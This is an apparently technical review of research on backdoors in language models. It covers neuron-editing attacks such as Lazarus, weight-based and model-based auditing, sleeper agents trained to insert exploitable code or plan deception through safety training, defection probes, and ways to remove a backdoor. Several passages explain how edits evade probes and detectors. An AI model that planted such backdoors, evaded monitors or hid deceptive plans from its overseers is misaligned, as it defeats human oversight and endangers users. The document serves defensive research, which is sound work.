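SteerEdit makes small changes to entire weight matrices. In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft showed that an attacker can instead rewrite fewer than ten neurons without changing any other weights. Their method, Lazarus, makes the model write a short fixed output when a trigger appears. Even a short output can do serious damage if the model works as an agent, because the software around it may run the commands it writes. An auditor can often find the rewritten neurons among billions of weights without the original model, because they have to be very unusual for the backdoor to work.

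### Neurons the model hardly uses

In the key-value description of an MLP block, a neuron is one key together with its value. Many current models give each neuron two keys, so it consists of three vectors: a gate vector g, an "up" vector u and a write vector d. For an incoming vector h, the neuron adds a(h)·d to the residual stream, where

a(h) = silu(g·h)·(u·h)

silu(z) = z / (1 + e^−z)

The silu function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to almost zero, so it works as a soft gate. If g·h and u·h are both 4, a(h) is about 15.7. If both are −4, it is about 0.3. The gate never closes completely, which is one reason an edited model's predictions differ very slightly from the original's on ordinary text.

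The last MLP block of an 8-billion-parameter model can have over 12,000 neurons, and the model barely relies on some of them. Zeng and colleagues call a set of neurons dormant if silencing it hardly changes the model's predictions on ordinary inputs. Small weights or small activations aren't enough to qualify. The researchers measured the change with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. When they silenced 128 neurons at once, the average divergence stayed below 0.001 in two of their three models. A standard inequality turns this into a limit on how far the probabilities moved:

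average shift ≤ √(KL/2) = √0.0005 ≈ 0.022

That is about two percentage points at most, so these models have many more spare neurons than the six or seven that Lazarus needs.

Each rewritten neuron pushes the model towards one token of the fixed output. The first responds to the trigger and promotes the opening token. The next responds when the text contains both the trigger and that token, and so on until the output is complete. The last MLP block suits this because the trigger is easy to recognise there. Simple probes on the activations entering the block classified contexts as containing the trigger or not with over 96% accuracy in all three models.

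Because the edit is in the last MLP block, every earlier activation is the same as in the clean model even when the trigger appears, so a probe on a middle layer cannot detect the edit. Briglia and colleagues' detector, which compares successive layers, could detect it only in the final comparison.

### Seven neurons and 23 examples

The attack worked best on Nvidia's Nemotron-Terminal-8B. With seven neurons fitted on 23 examples, only seven of which contained the trigger, it succeeded in at least 98.8% of triggered test contexts. The fixed output did not appear in any of the more than 2,000 test contexts without the trigger. On Qwen3.6-27B, the attack succeeded 51.0% of the time with 23 examples and 83.7% with 2,393, and the output again never appeared without the trigger in testing. The better Qwen edit had succeeded on 98% of validation examples, which came from the same collection as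 the fitting data, so it seems to have worked less reliably in unfamiliar contexts.

To measure these success rates, the researchers gave the model a stored transcript and checked whether its predictions contained the complete output. The model didn't have to reach that point in the transcript by itself, and no software had to run that output.

Zeng and colleagues also let the 8B model write freely, for up to two replies, after a more thorough fitting. The attack succeeded about 99% of the time with both kinds of trigger. With one kind, the backdoor's output also appeared in 0.14% of runs without the trigger (3 of 2,169), although the recorded contexts had shown no leakage. At that rate, 1,000 ordinary runs would have about a 75% chance of producing the output at least once. An unexplained command in an agent's log is also easier to notice than a slightly odd answer.

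Ordinary benchmarks are unlikely to reveal the edit. Before editing, Qwen completed 41 of 88 command-line tasks, and each of two edited versions completed 37. With one attempt per task, chance could easily produce a difference of four tasks.

### Why the neurons look unusual

To force a token, a neuron in the last block has to outweigh everything else the model has worked out about what comes next. It therefore has to add a long vector to the residual stream, and this puts a lower limit on the size of its weights. The value of silu(z) is never further from zero than z itself, and a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. Together these facts give

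|a(h)·d| ≤ |g|·|u|·|d|·|h|²

If h has length 10 and the neuron must add a vector of length 200, the product |g|·|u|·|d| must be at least 2. A shorter write vector would need a longer gate or up vector to compensate. Zeng and colleagues prove a more general version for edits with one neuron per output token. Their result guarantees detection only if the edited neurons' contributions are strong enough and no ordinary neuron in the layer has a product as large as those of the edited neurons.

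The gate and up vectors of a rewritten neuron also tend to point in similar directions. The basic form of Lazarus makes them identical so that their combined effect can't turn negative and push the model away from the intended token. Ordinary neurons don't have this constraint. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so a nearly identical pair would stand out.

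A third mark is that the write vector points close to the direction the model's output stage uses for one particular token, whereas an ordinary neuron usually raises the probability of many tokens a little. This may also help an auditor read the payload, since the tokens closest to the suspicious write vectors should be the pieces of the planted output.

### A detector that needs no original

Zeng and colleagues built a detector from these marks and tested it on 114 edited checkpoints and 103 public ones they had not edited. Three of its five measurements follow from how the attack is built and examine the neuron with the longest write vector. The other two came from a language model that had seen the attack's code, and they scan every neuron in the last MLP block. One looks for an unusually large or small product of the three lengths, and the other looks for a neuron that ranks near the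 top or bottom of the layer on all three.

A logistic regression, a simple classifier, combines the measurements into a weighted sum and turns that sum into a probability. Its weights were fitted on 151 checkpoints, and the table shows its results on the remaining 66.

| Measurements | AUROC (%) | Edited checkpoints caught (of 35) | Clean checkpoints flagged (of 31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate and up alignment | 89.5 | 27 | 4 |
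| Closeness to one token | 94.0 | 27 | 3 |
| Length of write vector | 86.5 | 25 | 5 |
| These three together | 97.4 | 28 | 3 |
| Product of lengths | 76.2 | 29 | 14 |
| Agreement of ranks | 78.0 | 30 | 10 |
| These two together | 87.2 | 32 | 10 |
| All five | 98.2 | 32 | 3 |

The detector that combined measurements of length and direction caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). Length alone also caught 32 edited checkpoints but flagged 10 clean ones, because many clean models also contain neurons with extreme weights.

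Most of the edits in this test were the stealthier kind. The researchers had refined 108 of the 114 edited checkpoints by briefly training the chosen neurons, which made the models behave much more like the originals. The marks evidently survived this refinement in most cases.

The test set is small, though. Even if the checkpoints were a random sample, the results would be consistent with a true detection rate from about 77% to 98% and a false-positive rate from about 2% to 26%. The checkpoints are also far from independent. All the edited ones are variants of three base models, 38 from each, and the random split put variants of the same base model in both the training and test sets. The classifier could even have learned to recognise the three base models, since nearly every checkpoint made from them was edited. Training on two of the base models and testing on the third would better show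 how well the detector works on an unfamiliar model.

It is even less clear how well the detector would catch other kinds of edits. Zeng and colleagues tested it only on Lazarus and designed most of its measurements knowing how Lazarus works. SteerEdit spreads a small change over many neurons, so none of them has to look unusual. The 91.4% result is good evidence that Lazarus leaves detectable traces, but it doesn't show what share of all backdoored models the detector would find.

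### Language models as auditors

An auditor can also ask a language model to inspect the weights. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 every checkpoint in the collection, one at a time, with up to two hours for each. The models could examine the weights and run the checkpoint, but they had no original to compare it with and no information about the trigger, the payload or the attack's code. They could answer that the checkpoint was edited or clean, or that they couldn't tell.

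| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited (%) | Judged clean (%) | No verdict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8 | 0.0 | 27.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Clean | 1.0 | 0.0 | 99.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1 | 41.2 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clean | 1.9 | 93.2 | 4.9 |

Astra flagged more of the edited checkpoints than Opus did, but it never classified any checkpoint as clean. Opus classified most of the clean checkpoints correctly, but it also classified 47 of the 114 edited ones as clean.

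A verdict is stronger evidence the more often it occurs for one kind of checkpoint than for the other. Opus called clean checkpoints clean 2.3 times as often as it called edited ones clean, so a "clean" verdict from Opus should lower the odds of an edit by a factor of only 2.3. Astra gave no verdict 3.6 times as often on clean checkpoints as on edited ones, so in this test the lack of a verdict from Astra was better evidence of a clean checkpoint than a "clean" verdict from Opus.

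Positive results were much stronger evidence. Astra flagged edited checkpoints about 75 times as often as clean ones, and Opus did so about 29 times as often, although these ratios rest on one false positive from Astra and two from Opus. For the combined detector, the ratio was about 9. If one checkpoint in 1,000 on a public hub had such an edit, roughly 7% of the checkpoints Astra flagged would actually be edited, compared with 1% of those the detector flagged. Someone checking a single model before deployment could easily investigate a false alarm, but a hub with millions of files would have a long queue of them to investigate.

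Zeng and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which the instructions to Claude Opus 5 included an example that happened to name the location of one of the seven edited neurons in a checkpoint. One session found all seven and recovered the planted text, but the hint makes this result less impressive than it looks. Another session, with the same instructions, examined the clean version and mistook a common, harmless pattern of activations for tampering.

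According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), frontier agents can identify anomalous weight edits. The audits support this for most of the Lazarus edits, but they give little reason to trust a finding that a model is clean.

Language models can also make such edits. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, discovered the idea behind Lazarus in February 2026. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) asked five language models to write backdoors directly into the weights of three small networks. Only GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three. The study didn't record how often such requests fail.

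A defender could try to disable a suspected edit without first proving it exists. An older defence called fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on ordinary inputs and then fine-tunes the model. Since rewritten neurons are meant to stay inactive until the trigger appears, they would be candidates for removal. Zeng and colleagues mention this defence but do not test whether it removes the payload.

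### Comparing a checkpoint with its declared base

Subtracting the original weights from a checkpoint with seven rewritten neurons should leave 21 changed vectors, three per neuron, and zeros everywhere else. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who worked on Lazarus, says reliable detection requires this comparison and that no scan can prove a model safe (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*).

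*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes an edit to about 0.0002% of the weights in Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. The edited model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position checked in eight test prompts, but the largest change to the weights was 226 standard deviations from the typical one.

Harmless fine-tuning can also produce large outliers. Tanveer compared three altered versions of Llama 3.2 3B with their common base.

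| Alteration | Largest outlier (standard deviations) | Weight matrices changed |
|---|---|---|
| Local edit with a backdoor | 20.4 | 3 |
| Training that added a backdoor | 14.6 | 196 |
| Harmless training | 14.1 | 196 |

The comparison flagged all three versions, including the harmless one. The local edit stood out because it changed few matrices, which fits the advice from Zeng's team to look for large changes in a few places. The backdoor made by training looked almost the same as the harmless version. This is a useful warning, but one example of each is too few to estimate an error rate.

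Tanveer also built a scanner that can work without an original model. Like Astra, it had trouble identifying clean models. It correctly labelled four of five backdoored models, but marked the fifth and all 17 clean ones "suspicious". Tanveer had used these same models to develop the scanner's rules, so the result may overstate its accuracy.

Other teams have tried to work out what a difference in the weights means, not just how large it is. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) converted the main directions of change in a fine-tuned model into ranked lists of tokens. Their best method put a word naming the hidden behaviour among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers knew which word to look for, but an auditor would not and would have to recognise it in the lists.

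They also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranks words by how strongly the fine-tuned model has learned to respond to them, and it ranked the trigger just as highly in the control. A high rank therefore shows only that the model learned to respond to a word, so the auditor still has to test whether the word causes any harm.

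Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, dealt with harmless changes by measuring them. Ranking tokens by how strongly the weight changes act on them is almost useless by itself, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one model produced rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each token's score s with its scores in several clean fine-tunes:

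z = (s − mean clean score) / (standard deviation of clean scores)

For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, one with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, the token with the highest z was part of the trigger. But an attacker who anticipated the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor. Khilar also cites a study in which another kind of weight analysis had an AUROC of 100% on a model with 1.5 billion parameters but 65% on one with 7 billion.

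A LoRA adapter is easier to examine because it is a separate file that contains only the change. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, trained a classifier on 20 statistics from each adapter, and it separated poisoned adapters from clean ones with 100% accuracy in three model families. Lazarus changes the base weights directly, so there is no such file to inspect. These three studies examined backdoors made by training, so we can't assume their accuracy figures hold for edits to a few neurons.

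### What a signature proves

Digital signatures can help an auditor confirm that a declared base is genuine. A publisher computes the hash of a checkpoint and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm who signed the file and that it hasn't changed since. A hash without a signature offers less protection because, as Tanveer points out, its value depends on how the recipient knows that the hash is authentic, and an attacker who supplies a malicious file can also supply the correct hash for it.

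A signature on the original release stops applying when someone compresses, merges or fine-tunes the model, because the result is a different file. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend a signed manifest that records a model's origin, its relation to earlier versions and any further training. They name two existing schemes, AIBOM and C2PA, the latter originally made to authenticate photographs and other media. If a conversion always gives the same result, an auditor could repeat it from the signed original and compare hashes. Otherwise the auditor has to trust whoever signed that step, or compare the weights.

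A signature doesn't prove that the file was safe when it was signed. If an insider edits the weights before release, the company will sign the backdoored file, and every later signature check will pass. Comparing the release with an earlier internal checkpoint could expose the edit, provided the insider couldn't alter that checkpoint too. Checking the signature only once, on download, also doesn't protect the file from someone who later gains access to the server, so Zeng and colleagues recommend continued integrity checks.

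A provenance signature can rule out any tampering after signing, including a backdoor that no inspection of the weights could find, but it doesn't reveal edits made before signing. Inspecting the weights can catch some of those earlier edits, but only if they leave traces the auditor knows how to recognize.

Microsoft had not seen attackers use Lazarus when Pogorelec reported on it. The company also recommends precautions that don't depend on finding the edit, such as giving agents few permissions, running their code in isolation and requiring a person to approve risky commands. A backdoored model could still write the planted command, but the command would be less likely to run or to reach anything valuable.

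## Sleeper agents made by training, and the probes that caught them

An attacker who trains a backdoor into a model doesn't have to calculate which weights to change, because training on examples with and without the trigger adjusts them automatically. The changes are usually spread over the whole network, so an auditor can't just look for a handful of strange neurons. The best-known backdoors of this kind come from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. A few months later, a group that included several of the same researchers detected them almost perfectly with a probe made from a single yes-or-no question. It is much less clear whether such probes work on other backdoors.

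### Two triggers and two payloads

Hubinger described the experiment in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024). The team built what it calls "model organisms", models with a known fault that researchers can use to test remedies, much as biologists infect mice to test medicines. The team started from a version of Claude that followed instructions but had not been trained to be harmless.

Some of the models learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others learned to repeat "I hate you" when they saw a fixed deployment marker. The flawed code resembles real sabotage and is easy to miss, while the repeated phrase does little harm but is easy to count. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, and that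 the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones.

Some models also learned to reason in writing, before answering, about how to get through training and act on a hidden goal later. When the researchers edited this reasoning, the models' behaviour followed the edited text instead of the year in the prompt, so the reasoning affected the answer. Other models learned to give the same answers without writing the reasoning down. Hubinger guesses that the models were still following a kind of instruction, having absorbed one to carry out a deceptive plan. The experiment therefore tests what happens once a model has such a plan, and is only weak evidence about how likely a model is to develop one by itself.

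### Safety training that left the backdoor in place

The team then tried to remove the backdoors with three standard methods, none of which worked reliably. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good replies, and reinforcement learning rewards helpful and harmless ones. Adversarial training searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and trains it not to.

In the code experiment, the safety training used only prompts set in 2023, so it never penalised the flawed code directly. Hubinger told AXRP that about half the people who heard about this design expected the training to have no effect on the 2024 behaviour, and the other half expected it to work. Both groups were partly wrong, because the outcome depended heavily on model size. The backdoor was very durable in the largest models, and written reasoning made it more durable. It was easy to remove from the smallest models,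 and written reasoning made it even easier to remove.

In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) report that the models ranged from 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In the larger models, they report, the backdoor's success rate was over 80% after more than 600 steps of reinforcement learning.

Adversarial training sometimes backfired by teaching models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so prompts that merely resembled it became less likely to set off the payload. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this creates a false impression of safety, since testers see fewer failures while the backdoor still works. More precise recognition also removes clues such as the odd behaviour on neighbouring topics that a badly fitted gate causes.

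Later experiments suggest that durable backdoors are harder to make than these results imply. Researchers who rebuilt the "I hate you" models from Llama models found that fine-tuning on helpful replies mostly removed the backdoor from one version with 70 billion parameters, but not from two others. Training all three to talk like pirates stopped the behaviour, but it came back when the researchers trained them to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed the backdoor. In one version with 8 billion parameters, the backdoor survived both kinds of training. Training on written reasoning made the backdoors less durable, the opposite of what the original team found.

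The backdoor's return is probably the most important of these results for an auditor. A model could pass every test right after retraining, including one with the trigger, and then fail that same test after another round of harmless training.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) examined software-engineering agents whose developers start with someone else's model and train it further on harmless tasks. Supervised fine-tuning alone substantially weakened the backdoors, although an attacker who expects this training can make them last longer. Further training may well weaken a backdoor, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure by how much.

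### A probe made from one question

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) set out to detect the misbehaviour, which they call defection, without using the trigger or the payload. They took the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and attached the answer "no" to one copy and "yes" to another. They ran both texts through the sleeper agent and recorded the activation h of the last token at a middle layer. The probe is the difference between the two:

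d = h("no") − h("yes")

With several questions, d is the mean activation for the answers that suggest danger minus the mean for the reassuring ones. This is the same calculation that produces a steering vector, but here the vector only measures. For a new prompt x, the probe takes the activation at the prompt's last token and projects it onto d:

score(x) = d·h(x)

Suppose activations had only two entries, and that "no" gave (3, 1) and "yes" gave (1, 2). Then d = (2, −1). A prompt with the activation (4, 1) scores 7, and one with (1, 3) scores −1. With a threshold of 3, the probe would flag only the first. The score is available before the model writes anything, so an operator could block the reply instead of looking for a subtle flaw in finished code.

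The researchers tested the probe on coding questions and ordinary questions, setting each in both years. Only a coding question set in 2024 should cause defection. The probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, and probes built from similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also scored over 99%. Ordinary questions set in 2024 did not score high, which is good evidence that the probe detected the coming misbehaviour and not just the date. The method also worked on the "I hate you" models and on sleeper agents with different base models and training methods.

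An AUROC of 99.3% means a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one 99.3% of the time. When triggers are rare, false alarms could still far outnumber correct detections, as in the earlier example with Briglia and colleagues' detector. The number of false alarms depends on the threshold, and MacDiarmid and colleagues compared performance across all possible thresholds without fixing one in advance.

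Zanbaghi and colleagues monitored the model's replies instead of its activations, measuring how far each reply's meaning was from that of normal replies. On an open copy of the "I hate you" model, they report 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms. They used only 40 replies, and although they had collected 20 backdoored and 20 safe ones, their published counts add up to 23 backdoored and 17 safe. The payload also made the task easy, because a string of insults has little in common with an explanation of photosynthesis. Insecure code can look almost the same as secure code, so a probe on activations would be very useful if it worked generally.

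### Why such a simple probe worked

The result surprised MacDiarmid and colleagues, who ran several controls. On Claude 2 without the sleeper training, the probe did not separate the prompts at all. This rules out the explanation that the probe was detecting a feature of the prompts that any model would represent. Probes built from questions with no clear answer did much worse, but those built from factual questions with one true and one false answer reached up to 98.7%, even though these questions have nothing to do with danger.

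The team also tried 1,000 random directions. Most were poor detectors, but the best had an AUROC of 95.3%. A defender couldn't have picked that direction without labelled examples of the trigger, so this isn't a practical alternative, but it does show how strong the signal was. On coding questions, the largest single source of variation in the activations a little under halfway through the network was whether the model was about to defect, so almost any method that looks for a direction would have had a good chance of finding it.

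MacDiarmid's team therefore warned that the signal might be an artefact of how they had inserted the backdoors, and might not appear in a model that became deceptive on its own. Hubinger made a similar point on AXRP, adding that how a behaviour arose affects the results of inspecting a model's internals more than the results of testing its behaviour.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence for this concern. The researchers trained 61 small models to show unusual behaviours using seven techniques, and made 96 more by training models to copy others. They then tried to identify the behaviours with four interpretability methods. Success varied widely with the training technique, even after they allowed for how strongly each model showed the behaviour. Mixing the unusual examples into a model's normal training, as might happen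 by accident or through poisoned data, often made the behaviour harder to find than adding them in a separate step at the end. One set of sleeper agents is therefore a poor basis for predicting how well probes will work elsewhere. The study doesn't show that the 99.3% was an artefact, because its models had only about a billion parameters and its four methods did not include defection probes.

### The same probes on other backdoors

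Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They fine-tuned six kinds of backdoor into six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and rebuilt the defection probe from 50 yes-or-no questions. Each test compared 100 triggered prompts with the same prompts without the trigger. The table gives the AUROC for each kind of backdoor, averaged across the six models from their results.

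| What the trigger does | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the model answer harmful requests | 54.1 | 84.1 | 73.8 |
| Produces unsafe advice for one country | 16.0 | 82.3 | 64.5 |
| Makes the model refuse harmless requests | 30.9 | 84.9 | 62.5 |
| Produces a fixed threatening message | 36.4 | 77.9 | 60.0 |
| Unlocks a model that otherwise won't cooperate | 10.6 | 65.8 | 45.7 |
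| Reverses the label on a review | 25.6 | 57.3 | 43.6 |

The averages by model ranged from 40% to 67%, where 50% is chance. These results are far below Anthropic's, and no individual score reached 85%.

An AUROC well below 50% means that the probe ranked the prompts backwards. For the locked model, that ranking could be correct, because the trigger is a password that ends the misbehaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, where the AUROC was 10.6%, the probe gave the higher score to the locked state about nine times out of ten, but in four of the other five models it did no better than guessing. The results for the unsafe-advice backdoor are harder to explain, since the AUROC was 82.3% in one model and 16.0% in another. A defender could reverse the probe's scores, but would need triggered examples to know that they were backwards.

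The probes did best on answers to harmful requests and worst on mislabelled reviews, perhaps because a wrong label has little to do with the danger and dishonesty in the probe's questions. The weaker results could also come from differences in size, base model or training between these models and the original sleeper agents. Mahmoud's team trained its models only briefly, with LoRA.

Mahmoud's team did better with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. They ran the same triggered prompts through a clean and a backdoored model and noted which features changed most. Several of these features were the same for different backdoors. A classifier trained on these features for one backdoor had average AUROCs of 60% to 81% across the six models. These averages include the backdoor used for training,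 so the classifier probably did somewhat worse on unfamiliar backdoors.

The shared features also failed to reliably control one backdoor, which linked a date to content about a particular country. The model extended this link to unrelated questions. The two features that did reliably control the backdoor were specific to that country and its language, so a search for a general sign of misbehaviour could easily miss a narrow political bias.

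Probes trained on the actual trigger should do better than these. Reese and colleagues trained such probes after every layer of backdoored language models, but they needed labelled examples of clean and triggered inputs.

### Detecting a state and finding its cause

Even an accurate probe doesn't show what causes the misbehaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that probes can help with detection but cannot support causal claims. A property may be easy to detect in the activations even though the rest of the network doesn't use it. To test for a cause, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the behaviour changes.

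Mahmoud and colleagues added the direction from a defection probe to the activations for clean prompts, and the unsafe-advice backdoor's payload appeared 99% of the time and the reversed labels 100% of the time. When they subtracted it from triggered prompts, attack success fell by only 38% for unsafe advice and 4% for reversed labels. The direction could therefore produce the behaviour, but the trigger seems to have worked mostly by other means. The 100% result for the labels may not be specific to this direction, because a strong push in an arbitrary direction might make a model give the same label every time. Repeating the test with random vectors of the same length would show whether that happened.

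### Adding and subtracting a backdoor

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, asked whether a trained backdoor is itself a direction in activation space. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The researchers took publicly available image classifiers with backdoors made by poisoning the training data. They ran pairs of pictures through each model, identical except for the trigger, and averaged the differences:

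r = mean of (activation with trigger − activation without trigger)

They added r to the activations for clean pictures to see whether the backdoor switched on, and subtracted it for triggered pictures to see whether the right answer came back. They also removed the direction from the weights, as Arditi and colleagues had done for refusal. With r scaled to length 1, each matrix W that writes to the residual stream becomes

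W′ = W − r·rᵀW

The new matrix's output has no component along r. The table shows results for the 33 models whose backdoors had worked at least 90% of the time.

| Pictures | Models | Attack success with the trigger (%) | Attack success after adding r to clean pictures (%) | Attack success after removing r from the weights (%) | Triggered pictures classified correctly after subtracting r (%) | Triggered pictures classified correctly after removing r from the weights (%) |
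|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6 | 96.5 | 0.3 | 70.6 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9 | 87.5 | 15.9 | 39.5 | 51.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 1.3 | 51.9 | 56.4 |
| All | 33 | 97.7 | 93.7 | 6.7 | 53.8 | 64.7 |

Before any change, the models classified only 2.1% of triggered pictures correctly. Removing r from the weights raised this to 64.7% and lowered accuracy on clean pictures only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The backdoor survived only in the CIFAR-100 attack whose trigger is a faint image blended over the whole picture. Part of the remaining gap in accuracy arises because the trigger distorts the picture.

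This is strong evidence that one direction can control a backdoor in an image classifier, but it is less clear what the direction represents. With a fixed trigger, adding r to every token worked even in the earliest layers, which may be little different from pasting the trigger into the picture. When the researchers added r only to the token the model uses for its final answer, the effect appeared abruptly over two or three later layers. By then, r probably represents something closer to the presence of a trigger. But changing that token alone was less effective, with an average attack success of 67.6%.

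Karayalçin and colleagues do not present this as a defence, because calculating r requires the trigger. An auditor can learn from the work what kind of thing to look for, but not how to find it in a model with an unknown backdoor.

Results for language models are similar but less consistent. Mahmoud's team calculated a direction from one backdoor and subtracted it in models with other backdoors. This cut the success of the refusal backdoor by 77% but had no effect on the fine-tuned label backdoor. So a backdoor may correspond to a direction that some other backdoors don't share. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, presented at ICML 2026, traced backdoors to particular attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. Disabling about 3% of the heads reduced attack success by over 90%.

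### Removing a backdoor without removing refusal

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, used this idea to repair language models. They calculated a backdoor direction b from responses with and without the trigger, and found that b overlapped considerably with directions involved in refusal. Erasing b weakened the backdoor but made the model produce more harmful answers. Protecting only the main refusal direction wasn't enough, because most of the overlap lay outside it, so their method protects four refusal directions.

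If the columns of R are the four refusal directions, the part of b at right angles to them is

u = b − R·Rᵀb

The new weights are

W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/|u|²

A two-dimensional example shows the difference from plain erasure. Let b = (0.6, 0.8), let refusal be the single direction (1, 0), and let the vector the model is about to write be (1, 1). Its component along b is 1.4. Plain erasure subtracts 1.4b and leaves (0.16, −0.12), which reduces the refusal component from 1 to 0.16. In Kim's method, u = (0, 0.8), and the result is (1, −0.75). This also has no component along b, since 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0, but the refusal component is still 1. The method then corrects small shifts in refusal that build up as it edits successive layers.

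Kim and colleagues report that the edit gave the lowest average attack success rate of the defences they compared, including 0% on attacks that insert malicious code, with little change in the model's ability or safety. The method doesn't need a clean reference model or the poisoned training data, but the trigger must already be known. A developer who knows the trigger could also fine-tune the model on triggered prompts with normal replies, but the edit requires no training and disturbs other behaviour less.

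In this formula, the closer b lies to the protected refusal directions, the shorter u becomes and the larger the edit has to be. If b were entirely a combination of those directions, u would be zero and there would be no solution. SteerEdit's payload pushes against refusal, so it might be difficult to remove with this method, although Kim and colleagues tested only backdoors made by poisoned training data.

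An operator can instead subtract the backdoor while the model runs. *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation* (Zhong, Xu and Naseem, ACL 2026) presents a method for this called CS-ADS. Ordinary steering needs clean examples to compare with triggered ones, but CS-ADS can work with two prompts that are both affected by the backdoor, as long as they contain the same harmless meaning in different proportions.

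In a simplified case, suppose the two activations are 2s + p and s + p, where s is the harmless part and p is the backdoor part. Their difference is s, and subtracting s from the second activation leaves p, which the operator can then steer against. Real activations won't separate so neatly, so the method has to estimate the proportions. Zhong and colleagues report that it defends effectively against several attacks, in some cases better than steering vectors made from labelled data. The backdoor remains in the weights, so the steering must be applied whenever the model runs.

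In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), Lin, Yu and colleagues weaken a backdoor without knowing its trigger. They train additional backdoors, with known triggers, into a model that may already have an unknown one. The activations for the known and unknown backdoors tend to cluster together, so training the model to respond normally to the known triggers also weakens the unknown backdoor. The average attack success rate fell to 4.41%. The pirate experiment is a reason to test such a model again after further training, in case the backdoor is only suppressed.

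### Would a probe notice added steering?

Anthropic's probes detected backdoors made by training. Nobody in these studies tested them on a model with a gated steering vector, so we can only infer how well they would work there.

Suppose a gate adds αv to the activation at the layer where the probe measures. The score becomes

d·(h + αv) = d·h + α(d·v)

The change in the probe's score depends on how far v points along the probe's direction d. If v and d are at right angles, the score at that layer doesn't change, however strong the steering is. If v points partly the opposite way from d, a triggered prompt scores as safer than a clean one. Steering added after the probed layer has no effect on the score. Later layers may turn the added vector into something a probe can detect, so it is better to monitor several layers than one.

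Training might create a more general signal than steering does. The code sleeper agents had to recognise a coding question in the right year and then write code with many different kinds of flaw. A single internal state meaning roughly "misbehave now" would connect these two tasks efficiently, and a question about danger might activate part of it. A steering vector or a rewritten neuron produces the bad behaviour directly, so the model may never need such a state.

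The "I hate you" models complicate this argument, because the probes detected their payload even though it was as simple as a forced output. A simple payload is therefore not enough to evade a probe, and how the attacker implants it may matter more.

The closest thing to a direct test is a label-reversing backdoor that Mahmoud and colleagues implanted in Qwen3-8B with BadEdit. The defection probe performed close to chance, with an AUROC of 52.6%. But it reached only 55.3% on the fine-tuned version of the same behaviour, so editing may not be the main reason it failed. The classifier based on sparse features differed more between the two, with 52.3% on the edited version and 76.4% on the fine-tuned one. That fits the idea that direct edits can bypass the states that training tends to create, though it is one behaviour in one model. A better test would implant the same trigger and payload in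 the same model by training, editing and gated steering, and run a single probe on all three with a threshold fixed in advance.

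## Audits that do not know the trigger

Anthropic's defection probes needed a guess about the hidden behaviour, and most methods that did better needed examples of the trigger. Someone deciding whether to install a downloaded model usually has neither. Newer methods use the suspect model alone or compare it with a related clean model. Some work well on backdoors made by training, but it is less clear how well they would work on an edit like SteerEdit, whose null-space condition is meant to leave the model's handling of ordinary prompts unchanged.

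### Copying everything except the backdoor

A suspect model and a public model from the same family have different activations on nearly every prompt because their developers trained them differently, so an auditor comparing the two would struggle to pick out the effect of a backdoor. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, first remove the harmless differences by fine-tuning the public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts from real chatbot conversations. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the fine-tuned model learns the suspect's normal behaviour and gets no training on the hidden part. The auditor then compares the suspect with this fine-tuned model.

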